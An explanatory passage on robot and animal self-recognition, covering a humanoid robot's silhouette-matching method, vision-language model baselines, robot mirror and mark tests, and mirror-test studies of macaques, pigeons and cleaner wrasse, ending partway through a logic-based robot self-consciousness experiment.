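The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 29 joints, and a fixed camera films it from about two metres in front. A ready-made program called SAM 3 extracts the silhouettes of the bodies in each picture. Each training example contains two silhouettes, the robot's and somebody else's, plus the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces. Chen and colleagues left out the robot's position in the room, and they centred and rescaled the silhouettes, so that the network could not identify the robot just by where it usually stands or how big it looks.

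The network learns from the timing of the pictures. One of the two silhouettes in the current frame must fit the current joint angles, though neither is labeled as the robot's. Silhouettes from another moment probably don't fit, because the robot has moved. Since the network is given the correct frame for each set of joint angles, it can learn which body is the robot's.

One network turns the posture into a list of 16 numbers, *p*, and another turns each silhouette into a list of the same length, *v*₁ or *v*₂. All the lists have length one when treated as arrows, so multiplying two of them together entry by entry and adding up gives 1 for a perfect match and less for a worse one:

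> *s*₁ = *p* · *v*₁ and *s*₂ = *p* · *v*₂

The program then makes a soft choice between the silhouettes, a technique called *attention*. It gives each one a weight and blends them:

> *w*₁ = exp(*s*₁/τ) / [exp(*s*₁/τ) + exp(*s*₂/τ)], *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁
>
> *b* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂

The constant τ, here 0.003, sets how sharply the program prefers the better match. Finally, a *contrastive loss* compares the posture with the blend from its own frame and with the blends from the other frames in a batch of 32:

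> loss for frame *i* = −log [ exp(*p*ᵢ · *b*ᵢ / λ) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ / λ) ]

The sum runs over every frame in the batch, including frame *i*, and λ is 0.01. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss, which is small when each posture fits its own frame better than it fits the others.

Suppose, with invented similarities, that the robot has raised its left arm. Its own silhouette scores 0.80 and the other body's scores 0.79. The difference is tiny, but dividing it by 0.003 gives 3.3, and exp(3.3) is about 28, so the weights come out at 0.97 and 0.03. The blend is nearly all robot and scores about 0.80. If the batch held just one other frame, with a score of 0.77, the loss would be

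> −log [ exp(80) / (exp(80) + exp(77)) ] = 0.05.

If the robot's own frame had also scored 0.77, the loss would be 0.69.

Early in training the similarities mean very little, and the program often favours the wrong body. Training corrects this because the other body moves independently of the robot's joints, so its silhouette doesn't help distinguish one moment from another. Over thousands of frames, only the robot's silhouette reliably lowers the loss. After training, the program picks the silhouette that scores higher.

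### People and identical robots

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the method separately on two datasets. One has 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person. The other has 9,000 simulated frames of two identical robots, which they made by dividing simulated robots into two pools and pairing them at random. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Robot and person (real) | Two identical robots (simulated) |
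|---|---|---|
| Full method, with attention | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Averaging instead of attention | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The result with the person doesn't show that the network used the joint angles. People and robots have different outlines, so the network could have scored well just by learning the robot's outline. That strategy can't work with identical robots, and the method did almost as well with them. Chen and colleagues also found that a posture matched the robot's silhouette from the same moment much better than its silhouettes from other moments. A more direct check would be to repeat the test with the person but give the network joint angles from the wrong moment. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the network would be recognising the robot by its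 outline rather than its posture.

The averaging variant does worse because it gives the irrelevant body's silhouette the same weight as the robot's, but this doesn't explain why it does so much worse with a person. One possible reason is that the person and the robot were in the same room. If the person tended to stand a certain way during one of the robot's routines, the person's silhouette would also help to identify the moment, and averaging would let the network rely on it. The random pairing in the simulation removed any such link.

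The method is sensitive to its settings. With τ at 0.03 instead of 0.003, accuracy with the person fell to 85.8%, and at 0.3 it fell to 68.8%. In the example above, a τ of 0.3 would give weights of 0.51 and 0.49, which is practically averaging. Accuracy also varied unevenly with the length of the lists. It was 75.4% with 8 numbers, 99.7% with 16, 93.4% with 32 and 98.6% with 64. There is no obvious reason why 32 should do worse than both 16 and 64, so some of this variation is probably luck in training. The main result of 99.69% is the best from all these settings and was apparently measured on the same frames used to compare them, so a fresh recording would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

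### Vision-language models on the same task

The last four rows of the table show results for *vision-language models*, general-purpose AI models that take pictures and text. They received the scene and the joint angles but no training on the task. Chen and colleagues report that these models scored at or marginally above chance, and conclude that current models can't connect a set of joint angles to the body that has them.

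That description doesn't quite fit the results. LLaVA's 77% with the person is well above chance and better than the averaging variant. It fell to 49% with identical robots, as expected if the model had been picking the robot-shaped outline. GPT-5.5's 62% with identical robots is also above chance. The percentages in that column are consistent with a test set of 1,800 frames, on which guessing would seldom score above 53%. GPT-5.5's 43% with the person is harder to explain, because the outline alone could have given the answer. The form of the question may have caused the errors.

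The comparison is also uneven, because the full method learned from thousands of examples, while the vision-language models had to interpret 29 angles without any experience of which way each joint turns. Their scores reflect performance without training on this task, so they are weak evidence about whether the models could learn it.

These baselines are also dated, because the paper appeared in June 2026 and newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have come out since. No one seems to have published a rerun of the test with newer models, but in November Dai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OVOK*, tried some of them on the reverse task, reading a robot arm's joint angles from video. On 59 real clips, GPT-6 Astra was off by an average of 41.6 degrees per joint, Claude Opus 5.5 by 42.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 46.9. Specialised programs, which also received the camera's calibration, were off by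 about 11.

Even with errors of 40 degrees, these models might still pick out a body, since a rough estimate is enough when one robot has its arm up and the other has it down. Dai and colleagues also let each model write and improve its own measuring tools over 15 rounds, using simulated videos with known joint angles, and the errors fell to between 6.0 and 8.8 degrees. A current model might therefore be able to solve the silhouette task by writing a program for it. However, the models in *OVOK* had an exact description of the arm's geometry, which would give such a model an advantage over the G1.

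Newer models can use a robot's private signals in other ways. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, operating a real robot without force sensors, treated a change in joint effort as a sign of contact.

Another way to test self-identification is to let the model act. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) gave eight vision-language models control of a simulated body whose colour they could see only in a mirror. Each model had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour. In one condition, the room also contained one to six other agents, so the model had to work out which reflection moved when it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 71%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus at 67%.

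Those scores probably overstate the ability. Some of the other agents could have the same colour as the model's own body, so the model could pick the wrong reflection and still choose the right cube. When Ziliotto and colleagues took the mirror away in the version without other agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly 52% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, although neither had any evidence to base the choice on. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better among other agents than alone with the mirror (43%), which is odd if the score measures how well it identifies itself. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

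Models from the same period also had trouble keeping track of a body they were steering. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that directed a simulated human body through houses, using the view from its head and a text record of recent steps. Software handled balance and gait. Gemini 3.1 did best at finding a piece of furniture, walking to it and sitting down, succeeding in 16.8% of attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.4%. The models usually recognised the furniture when it was in view, but they often failed to detect whether they had reached it or had bumped into something. They had no joint readings, so the task tested tracking the body's position rather than matching the body to a picture.

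### From the chosen silhouette to a model of the body

Chen and colleagues wanted more than a label. To learn the shape of its body, a robot needs to know which body to study, yet recognising that body seems to require knowing its shape. Their method gets round this because choosing a silhouette doesn't require a three-dimensional model. (The first network does learn something about the body, namely which outlines go with which joint angles.)

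The program then trains another network on the chosen silhouettes. From a point in space and the robot's joint angles, position and orientation, this network estimates how solid the robot is at that point. To compare these estimates with a flat silhouette, the program combines them along the line of sight through each pixel. If the line passes through something solid, the pixel should belong to the robot. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted silhouette and the chosen one.

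This only works if most of the silhouettes are the robot's own. To test how many mistakes the network could tolerate, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's. They measured the overlap between the predicted body and the true one as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

| Correct silhouettes | Overlap with the true body |
|---|---|
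| 100% | 0.902 |
| The system's own choices | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

The system's own choices worked as well as perfect labels. When a few silhouettes were wrong, the predicted body kept its shape, but a faint second figure appeared where the other body stood. When half were wrong, the robot had almost disappeared from the model's predictions.

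Part of the steep final drop probably comes from how the overlap is measured. A network that minimises squared error predicts roughly the average of conflicting labels. If half the labels are wrong, the average over the robot's body is about 0.5, which is also the cut-off for counting a point as body, so small fluctuations determine whether the robot appears at all. The mean squared error, which has no cut-off, rises more evenly, from 0.0024 with perfect labels to 0.0191 at 60% and 0.0280 at 50%. The substituted silhouettes were also random. If a robot consistently confused itself with the same neighbour in the same posture, the mistakes might do more damage than this test suggests.

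The real robot used the body model to work out how to touch a small lamp on a table, and its hand came close enough to switch the lamp on in 44 of 50 attempts. When the lamp stood behind a board with a round hole, the robot reached the lamp through the hole in 10 of 14 attempts.

### What the test leaves out

In these experiments the robot sees itself through a camera across the room. Its silhouette at a given heading depends on the camera's position, so moving the camera a quarter of the way around the robot would presumably require retraining the network. A mirror would cause a similar problem, because the reflection of a robot with its left arm raised has the outline of one with its right arm raised, and the network would match it to the wrong posture.

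SAM 3 divides the picture into bodies. Chen and colleagues found it reliable enough, but they acknowledge that its mistakes would affect every later step. One would expect such mistakes in crowded scenes, where bodies hide parts of each other. In simulated tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the success rate was 63% when an identical arm partly overlapped the robot's own, compared with 74% to 87% when it stood elsewhere.

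The identical robots were never in the same room, even in simulation, because the pairs came from separate pools. Neither robot could block the view of the other, and nothing made them adopt the same posture. Two robots working side by side on the same job might constantly match postures. If they also faced the same way, their silhouettes would be identical and the method could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

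The test is also a forced choice between two bodies, one of which is always the robot. *humanoid self model*, the project's web page, calls the task an "operational self-instance assignment problem". If the robot were absent, the program would still identify one of the bodies in view as the robot. Nico's program, by contrast, could label everything in view "inanimate" or "animate other", and TIAGo could answer "other". Requiring a minimum similarity score might fix this, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Adding more bodies would also increase the risk of error. If each extra robot had an independent 0.5% chance of matching better than the true body, ten of them would reduce accuracy to about 95%.

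### Posture without commands

Chen and colleagues define the self as the visible body whose configuration *changes* in agreement with the robot's internal state. But their program judges each frame separately, from the posture at that moment, and never receives a motor command.

The method is therefore more relevant to ownership than to agency, as was the network that predicted the Nao's camera picture from its joint angles. The robot should be able to identify its body even while somebody else moves its arm, but it can't tell who is moving it, and it wouldn't detect that a command had failed because the arm was stuck.

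Commands would also help when two identical robots hold the same pose, since their silhouettes look the same. If one of the robots sends a command to move its arm, and only one of the two bodies moves an arm just afterward, the timing shows the robot which body is its own.

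## Touching a mark seen only in the mirror

TIAGo could recognise its reflection by its movement, but it would not have noticed a sticker on its own head, as the mark test requires. After fifty years of mirror tests, researchers had lists of species that pass or fail but little idea of how any of them do it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore broke the test into steps. Their process model comes down to five:

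1. The subject identifies the image as itself, from how it moves, how it looks or both.
2. It notices something on its face that doesn't belong there.
3. It converts the mark's place in the mirror into a place on its own body.
4. It wants to do something about the mark.
5. It reaches, either in one movement aimed beforehand or by steering its hand with the help of the mirror.

A subject can touch the mark without completing the first step. Someone who sees a crumb on a friend's chin often wipes their own, and a chimpanzee that mistook its reflection for another animal with a painted brow might likewise check its own brow. Hoffmann and colleagues say this should not count as a pass and that experimenters need to control for it.

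The third step is the hardest to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that any animal works out the mark's position from the optics of the mirror. They think the animal more likely locates the mark relative to landmarks such as the nose or mouth, then reaches for it much as it would reach for a spot where something had touched its skin. If the hand lands slightly off target, touch may guide it the rest of the way.

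### Mitchell's two theories

Hoffmann and colleagues started from two theories that Robert Mitchell proposed in 1993 about the abilities that let an animal pass the mark test. His *inductive theory* involves two abilities. The first is visual-kinesthetic matching, which means relating the felt position or movement of one's body to how it would look, as an imitator must. The second is understanding mirror correspondence, which means knowing that a mirror accurately shows whatever is in front of it and that the image changes when the thing does. An animal with both abilities is likely, but not certain, to pass.

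Mitchell's *deductive theory* is stricter, because it lists three abilities that are together necessary and sufficient. The animal must again understand mirror correspondence. It must also fully grasp object permanence, which for Mitchell includes representing its own body as one continuous object in space. Finally, it must "objectify" body parts, so that it recognises a hand as a hand whether it is its own or another animal's, and even when it sees the hand apart from the body. Such an animal can reason that since its hand is part of its body, the mirror shows its hand, and mirrors are accurate, the rest of the figure in the mirror must be the rest of its body.

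Under the inductive theory, a subject that matches movements well but can't reason like this will probably pass, whereas under the deductive theory it can't. A robot is a convenient subject for settling the question because its builders know what they left out. Hoffmann and colleagues kept visual-kinesthetic matching and mirror correspondence in their process model. They left out the other two abilities, which they thought would be very hard to build, and hoped a robot could pass without them.

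Mitchell also noticed a circular problem. An animal that recognises its reflection by comparing it with a stored image of its face must have got that image somewhere, most obviously from a mirror in which it had already recognised itself. Recognition by movement avoids this circularity, because a robot can first identify the moving image as its own and then study what it looks like.

### A Nao that reaches for a sticky note

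Hoffmann and colleagues built a simplified version of their model for the Nao, the small humanoid that Lang and colleagues had used to predict the sight of its arm. They worked mostly on the second step, noticing the mark.

The robot needs a model of how its face normally looks. A neural network takes the angles of the head's turn and tilt and produces a picture of the face as it should appear in the mirror. Training reduces the squared difference between this picture and the real one. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Both networks reproduced the face about equally well, but the autoencoder's numbers did not correspond to the angles of the head.

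They used a simulated Nao for the measured tests. They collected 1,300 greyscale mirror images while the head moved at random by up to 5 degrees in each direction, and trained the networks on 80% of them. They then pasted a mark, such as a 14 × 14 pixel rectangle, onto each of the remaining images in a random colour and place.

Subtracting the predicted face from the real one shows the mark, but it also shows everything the network predicts badly, such as the eyes and reflected light. The program therefore compares each pixel's error with that pixel's usual error, and divides by how much the error usually varies:

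> surprise = (current error − usual error) / variance of the error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a mark on the forehead and that one eye has caught the light.

| Part of the face | Usual error | Variance | Current error | Surprise | Surprise with variance set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead, marked | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 450 | 0.18 |
| Eye, catching the light | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 20 | **0.20** |

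With the variance included, the mark is by far the most surprising thing on the face. Without it, the robot would reach for its eye. Hoffmann and colleagues found much the same when they set every variance to 1. Many parts of the face then stood out, and the program no longer separated the mark properly. They concluded that the variance mattered more than the prediction error itself. (They call their formula the Mahalanobis distance, which would normally divide by the standard deviation. In this example that gives 9 against 2, so the mark still wins.)

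The program ignores surprising patches of fewer than 30 pixels and takes the most surprising remaining patch to be the mark. Hoffmann and colleagues scored the program by the fraction of the chosen patch that lay on the real mark. A patch that covered only one corner of the mark would get a perfect score, but this hardly matters because the robot only has to touch the mark.

For the real robot, the experimenters trained the face network on 800 mirror images. They then taught the reach by manually moving the robot's head and left arm until its hand was close to a mark, recording five joint angles, and repeating this for marks in other places. A second, very small network learned to turn the mark's position in the picture into those five angles. The test marks were sticky notes of various colours and sizes, which the experimenters moved after every reach. They repeated the training and the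 test on another Nao that looked different, with custom covers and pressure-sensitive skin on its face. The paper illustrates three reaches by each robot and gives no success rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the robot passes by skipping some of the steps in their own model. It never identifies the image as its own, because they assumed it had already done so by movement, as TIAGo could. It presumably would also touch its forehead if it looked through a window at an identical Nao wearing a sticky note, which is the false pass they warn about in animals. In place of a motive, it has a rule that starts the reach whenever the program finds a mark. It also doesn't convert the mark's position in the mirror into a position on its body. The second network maps pixels directly to joint angles, which works because the robot stood at a fixed distance from the mirror. If someone turned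 the mirror a little, the same mark would appear elsewhere in the picture and the hand would go to the wrong place.

The experiment doesn't show which of Mitchell's theories is right. The robot reaches for the mark without object permanence or any idea of body parts, but it also does no visual-kinesthetic matching in the mirror, because its builders supplied the result of that matching. The experiment does show that prediction error scaled by its usual variance is enough for a robot to pick out a new mark on a familiar face.

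### Using a mirror to locate things

At Yale, Justin Hart and Brian Scassellati had meanwhile worked on the conversion that the Nao skips. Their robot, again Nico, already had a model of how its arm related to its cameras, so it could calculate where its hand was. It recorded the hand's reflection in a mirror in several poses and calculated the one viewpoint consistent with all of them. It could then treat the mirror as an extra camera at that viewpoint and calculate where a reflected object was in space.

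Hart and Scassellati compared the calculated position of the hand with the position given by the robot's model of its arm. The two differed by 31.55 mm on average when the cameras saw the hand through the mirror, and by 5.12 mm when they saw it directly. With an error of three centimetres, the robot would usually still touch a large sticky note, but it would often miss a spot of dye on an eyebrow. Unlike the Nao's shortcut, though, this method doesn't depend on where the mirror stands, because the robot can watch its hand again and recalculate.

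Journalists overstated the result. In August 2012 the headlines included Live Science's *Robot Close to Passing Mirror Test* and Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012), a summary of a BBC story. In a Science Illustrated article headlined *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*, Hart explained that his test differs from Gallup's and concerns the use of a mirror for spatial reasoning. He told the Yale Daily News that he planned to go further. Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and its colouring, then he would change something about its appearance and have the robot find the difference in a mirror. When Hoffmann and colleagues reviewed robot mirror studies in 2020, they credited Hart with geometry, computer vision and kinematics, and did not mention a mark.

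Like monkeys, some other animals can find things with a mirror without recognising themselves in it. African grey parrots find hidden objects this way, and *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror* (Bradford, 2026) reports experiments in which octopuses located an item from its reflection alone. Locating reflected objects, which Nico did, is therefore a separate skill from recognising oneself.

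A robot can learn where its own face is without a mirror. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Fuke, Ogino and Asada in which a robot learns how each joint movement shifts its hand in the camera picture. By adding up these shifts, it can estimate the hand's position even when the hand is out of view. When the hand touches the face, the robot links the estimated position with the touch, and these links form a map of the face. A robot with such a map would know where its forehead was before it saw a mirror, and would only have to recognise a forehead in the reflection.

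### Three identical robots at one mirror

Chen and colleagues never tested identical robots in the same room. In *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, however, Zeng, Zhao and Bai (2018) put three identical-looking robots in front of one mirror and had them move their arms at random at the same time. Each robot had to work out which reflection was its own.

The "brain-inspired bodily self model" consists of simulated neurons that send brief pulses. It learns by *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, which strengthens the connection from one neuron to another when the first fires just before the second. Each of the three robots sees the arm angles of all three, but only its own arm consistently matches its commands. In one example, a robot repeatedly moved its arm to 88 degrees while the other two made 100 random movements each. The strongest connection from the 88-degree command then led to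 the visual signal for 88 degrees, so the robot predicted it would see that angle the next time it gave the command.

Each robot compared the angles it expected with those it saw, accepting differences of up to 4 degrees in angle and 2 seconds in timing. The angle limit came from measurements in which the seen angle typically differed from the expected one by 3.69 degrees. All three robots chose correctly in all nine tests. Mistakes were fairly unlikely because each cycle of movement contained 20 points to compare. If arm angles were spread evenly around a full circle, another robot's arm would fall within 4 degrees of the expected angle by chance about once in 45 tries. A real arm has a narrower range, so chance matches would be more common, but 20 in a row would still be very unlikely.

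The robots also learned what their body parts looked like, from 1,000 pictures each of the left arm, the right arm, their own head and other heads. But in the test that *BrainCog* (2022) describes, they only had to choose a reflection. Zeng and colleagues called this a mirror test and said that the robots passed, though there was no mark to find or reach for. The experiment covers the first of Hoffmann and colleagues' five steps rather well, because the robots couldn't use appearance to choose.

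### Pigeons and macaques that learned the parts

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to show that the mark test might mean nothing. In 1981, long before anyone programmed a robot to reach for a mark, he, Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza published their experiment. According to Nautilus, they spent ten days using food rewards to train three pigeons, first to peck at blue dots the birds could see on their own bodies, and then to use a mirror to find dots. For the test, each pigeon had a dot on its body and wore a bib that covered the dot whenever the bird leaned forward to look. In front of the mirror, the pigeons bobbed and pecked at the part of the bib that hid the dot.

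Untrained pigeons don't touch a mark they can see only in a mirror. If they can combine two rewarded habits into something that looks like a pass, then passing the test doesn't by itself require a concept of self. The pigeon result is in some dispute. The primatologist de Waal (2019) says in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that it has proven impossible to replicate. But Uchino and Watanabe reported self-directed pecking in 2014, and Behaviorist Book Club, which reprints their abstract, lists the finding as positive. Uchino and Watanabe tested only two birds, so their study is weak evidence either way.

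Rhesus macaques had consistently failed the test. *Monkeys can learn to see themselves in the mirror* (2015) describes how Chang and colleagues sat macaques in front of a mirror and shone a mildly irritating laser on their faces, so that each monkey felt a spot where it saw one. After two to five weeks of this training, the monkeys touched spots on their faces that they could see in the mirror but not feel. Without being trained to, five of the seven also looked at or sniffed their fingers after touching a mark, as Gallup's chimpanzees had done, and used the mirror to inspect other parts of their bodies.

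To check whether the monkeys had just learned to touch their own faces whenever they saw a monkey with a spot, the researchers put them in a cage with a marked companion. Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* reports that they rubbed and licked the companion's mark and left their own faces alone. De Waal interprets the same behaviour differently. He says that after thousands of rewarded trials the monkeys touched marks wherever they saw them, on walls, on other monkeys and on themselves. Both readings can be right. The training evidently made the monkeys want to reach for spots, which is the fourth step. But a monkey that reaches for every spot still has to work out that the one in the mirror is on its own face and not behind the glass, and macaques had never done that before the training.

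The same group then trained monkeys without using the face as a target. *Monkeys Show Spontaneous Mirror Self-Recognition After Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017) reports that the researchers held the monkeys' heads still in front of a mirror and taught them to touch a laser spot on a board beside them. The monkeys could see the spot only in the mirror. After several weeks, the researchers moved the spot to the face, and all three monkeys touched it. All three also passed the ordinary mark test with dye. In their home cages, they used mirrors to look at parts of themselves they couldn't normally see, while untrained monkeys did not.

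This experiment is the closest that animal research has come to the way a robot builder adds one component and checks whether the rest then works. The component here was the match between a place in the mirror and an arm movement. The result fits Mitchell's inductive theory well, since the training combined matching with practice in how mirrors behave and taught nothing about object permanence or body parts. The monkeys may already have had those abilities, though. The researchers conclude that macaques fail the test because they lack this match, not because they lack a bodily sense of self. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, because the training also gave the monkeys a reason to touch spots, so they gained two of the five steps at once.

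Motivation alone does not seem to be enough. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) describes a study in which researchers marked marmosets with chocolate paste to make the mark more attractive, but the marmosets still did not use the mirror to explore it. Noticing the match in time that Nico relied on does not seem to be enough either. The same review reports that capuchin monkeys clearly distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, yet showed no explicit sign of self-recognition.

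### Fish that scrape their throats

The most disputed passes come from the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about six centimetres long that eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection at first. Over the next few days the attacks died down, and the fish began to behave oddly near the glass, for example by swimming upside down. They averaged 36 of these odd acts an hour, and did none of them when they saw another fish through a clear divider. By the second week the odd behaviour had mostly stopped, and the fish spent more time quietly in front of the mirror.

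A wrasse can't touch its own throat, but it can scrape its throat on sand or a rock, as many fish do to try to dislodge parasites. Kohda and colleagues injected a small brown mark under the throat skin of four fish. Three scraped their throats once they could see the mirror, 37 times in total. None of the four had done so before marking, with a transparent mark, or with the brown mark while a sheet covered the mirror. Four other fish had marks on their heads, but the researchers did not count their scraping because some had scraped their faces before they had a coloured mark.

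De Waal was not persuaded. An injected mark may hurt or itch, and the transparent mark controls for the sensation alone but not for a sensation combined with a visible spot. Macaques also respond to that combination. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) reported that monkeys with head implants directed behaviour at their own bodies in front of a mirror, but de Waal thinks they could probably feel the implants as well as see them. He would say that the monkeys and the fish passed a "felt mark test". He also points out that scraping is a single fixed movement that many fish perform anyway, and that a wrasse may have mistaken its reflection for another fish with a parasite.

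Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested these objections separately. All 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none did without the mirror. Fish that saw another fish with the same mark didn't scrape, which counts strongly against the idea that they were reacting to another fish's parasite. When the researchers injected the mark deeper, the fish scraped without a mirror, so wrasse do respond to a mark they can feel. Blue and green marks had no effect, so a faint itch plus any visible spot is probably not enough to cause scraping, but a faint itch plus a spot that looks like a parasite might be.

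*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports a later experiment in which all ten fish passed the mark test. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* explains that before these fish had seen a mirror, they were aggressive towards photographs of themselves and of strangers alike. After the mark test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture. A photograph doesn't move with the fish, so they must have learned what they look like, presumably at the mirror. The Nao's builders assumed the same order, with movement first and appearance afterwards.

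Earlier studies gave animals days or weeks with a mirror before marking them, but the newest experiment on wrasse reversed that order. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), the researchers marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats, the first after about 20 minutes, according to *The Fish In The Mirror Knows Who They Are* (2026) in the newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB. The newsletter reports that all six did so within four hours, while *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Tierwelt, gives two hours. The researchers argue that fish this quick must have had a sense of self before they saw the mirror.

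These wrasse had never seen their own throats unmarked, so they can't have noticed the mark as the Nao does, by comparing the reflection with a stored picture of their normal appearance. They probably noticed it because wrasse spend their lives looking for small brown spots on fish. The result for blue and green marks also supports this explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues had already warned that a mark may stand out by itself, in which case the test measures the ability to reach with the help of a mirror, not knowledge of one's own face.

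Kohda and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the fish meet the criteria of the mark test, but that this does not make them self-aware. A wrasse may perceive the body in the mirror as its own without thinking about itself. Kohda and colleagues also argue that critics who accept scraping as self-directed in dolphins can't reject it here just because the animal is a fish. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) goes further, arguing that ordinary associative learning can hardly explain a pass, because the animals go straight to the mark without training or trial and error.

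Results are seldom clear-cut, even for animals considered more intelligent than fish. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Reiss, 2026) describes four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two of them, a mother and her offspring, used the mirror to look at themselves, and the mother passed one of a series of mark tests. Kohda and colleagues note that only one of three elephants and two of five magpies passed in the studies credited with showing self-recognition in those species.

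### Whether an engineered pass counts

In 2015, James Anderson and Gordon Gallup reviewed and rejected attempts to "promote and engineer" self-recognition. In their view, Chang and colleagues' macaques had merely done what they had been trained to do. The objection applies even more plainly to robots, since somebody has written or trained everything they do. Lanillos and colleagues quote a version of it about machines, which says that programming a machine to imitate some features of self-recognition doesn't make the mechanisms "the same, similar, or even remotely related".

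De Waal is just as dismissive of training. He compares the trained animals to a monkey taught to type "to be or not to be", and accepts only an untrained response to the first mark an animal sees. But he argues that every animal needs some sense of itself, whereas critics of training usually hold that only a few species have a self-concept. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it jumps. He expects self-awareness to build up in layers, "like an onion". Capuchins fail the mark test, but in one of his experiments females made eye contact with their reflection about 38 times as often as with a strange monkey, so they don't treat it as a stranger either. He places macaques, and perhaps wrasse, at an intermediate level, where training or a mark they can feel may bring them closer to passing.

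This gives the training experiments more value than his joke about typing suggests. If self-recognition comes in degrees, the amount and kind of training an animal needs indicate what it already had. A macaque that needs a few weeks of training with a spot on a board, and then starts inspecting its own back unprompted, was presumably closer to self-recognition to begin with than a pigeon that has to be rewarded for each component of the behaviour. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* notes that some young children, too, pass when prompted but not spontaneously, and considers it debatable whether acquired and spontaneous recognition reflect different levels of self-awareness.

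In reply to Anderson and Gallup, Lanillos and colleagues agree that it is debatable whether any robot recognises itself as a chimpanzee does, and say that they study the underlying mechanisms. Hoffmann and colleagues call their approach "understanding by building". They want to know which components are enough to produce the behaviour, and they don't treat the mirror test as something to pass or fail, since an engineer can arrange a pass in many ways. The Nao notices a mark using just a picture and a table of variances, which anyone who thinks this takes a concept of self has to explain.

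That reply is fair, but it only works for the components a robot really has. None of the robots here completes all five steps by itself. TIAGo and the robots used by Zeng and colleagues identify the image, the Nao notices the mark, and Nico converts a place in the mirror into a place in space. Kim and colleagues' simulated agent with a self-prior has something like a reason to reach, although it feels its sticker directly. An engineer could presumably combine these parts in one machine. If each part had learned from something other than marks in mirrors, the robot's first reach for a mark would be new behaviour, as the 2017 macaques' first touch to the face was, and de Waal's comparison with typing would be much weaker.

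Such a robot would still show only that one set of mechanisms is enough to pass the test. To find out whether animals use the same mechanisms, Hoffmann and colleagues propose watching how subjects reach, including where they look, how long they take, and whether they feel around for the mark after a near miss. They also ask whether subjects ever reach for the matching spot on the wrong side of the face. A mark on the left cheek appears on the left of the mirror, where a person standing opposite would have their right cheek. A subject that mistook the reflection for somebody else and copied the mark's position onto its own face would therefore touch its right cheek, while one that treated the image as its own would touch the left.

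## Robots that say they recognise themselves

A subject passes the mark test by reaching for a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. Some robotics projects instead count the right spoken or written statement as a pass.

A robot's statement that it recognises itself is easy to check but weak evidence by itself, because a programmer can supply it directly. A doll that plays a recording of "That's me!" whenever its camera detects a face would be right in front of a mirror but wrong when it saw someone through a window. To find out why a robot makes the statement, an experimenter has to change the possible causes one at a time. If the robot still says "That's me" when an identical robot replaces the reflection, it is probably responding to the figure's appearance. If it says so only when the figure's movements match those of its own arm, the statement depends on self-detection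 and is as reliable as the detection method.

### Three Naos and a silencing pill

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015) turned a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi into a robot experiment. Three robots each take one pill from a set of five. Two of the pills leave a robot unable to speak, and the other three do nothing. A tester then asks which pill each robot received, and an answer counts only if the robot can prove it.

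The experimenters used real Nao robots, tapping each one on the head instead of giving it a pill, and muted two of them. When the tester asked the question, each robot searched for a proof that it had not taken a silencing pill, found none, and tried to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot made a sound. It heard itself, searched again, and said "Sorry, I know now!", adding that it could prove it had not received the silencing pill.

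In ordinary language, the proof runs:

1. A robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak at any later time.
2. I took my pill before the tester asked the question.
3. After the question, I said "I don't know".
4. If I had taken a silencing pill, I could not have said that (from 1 and 2).
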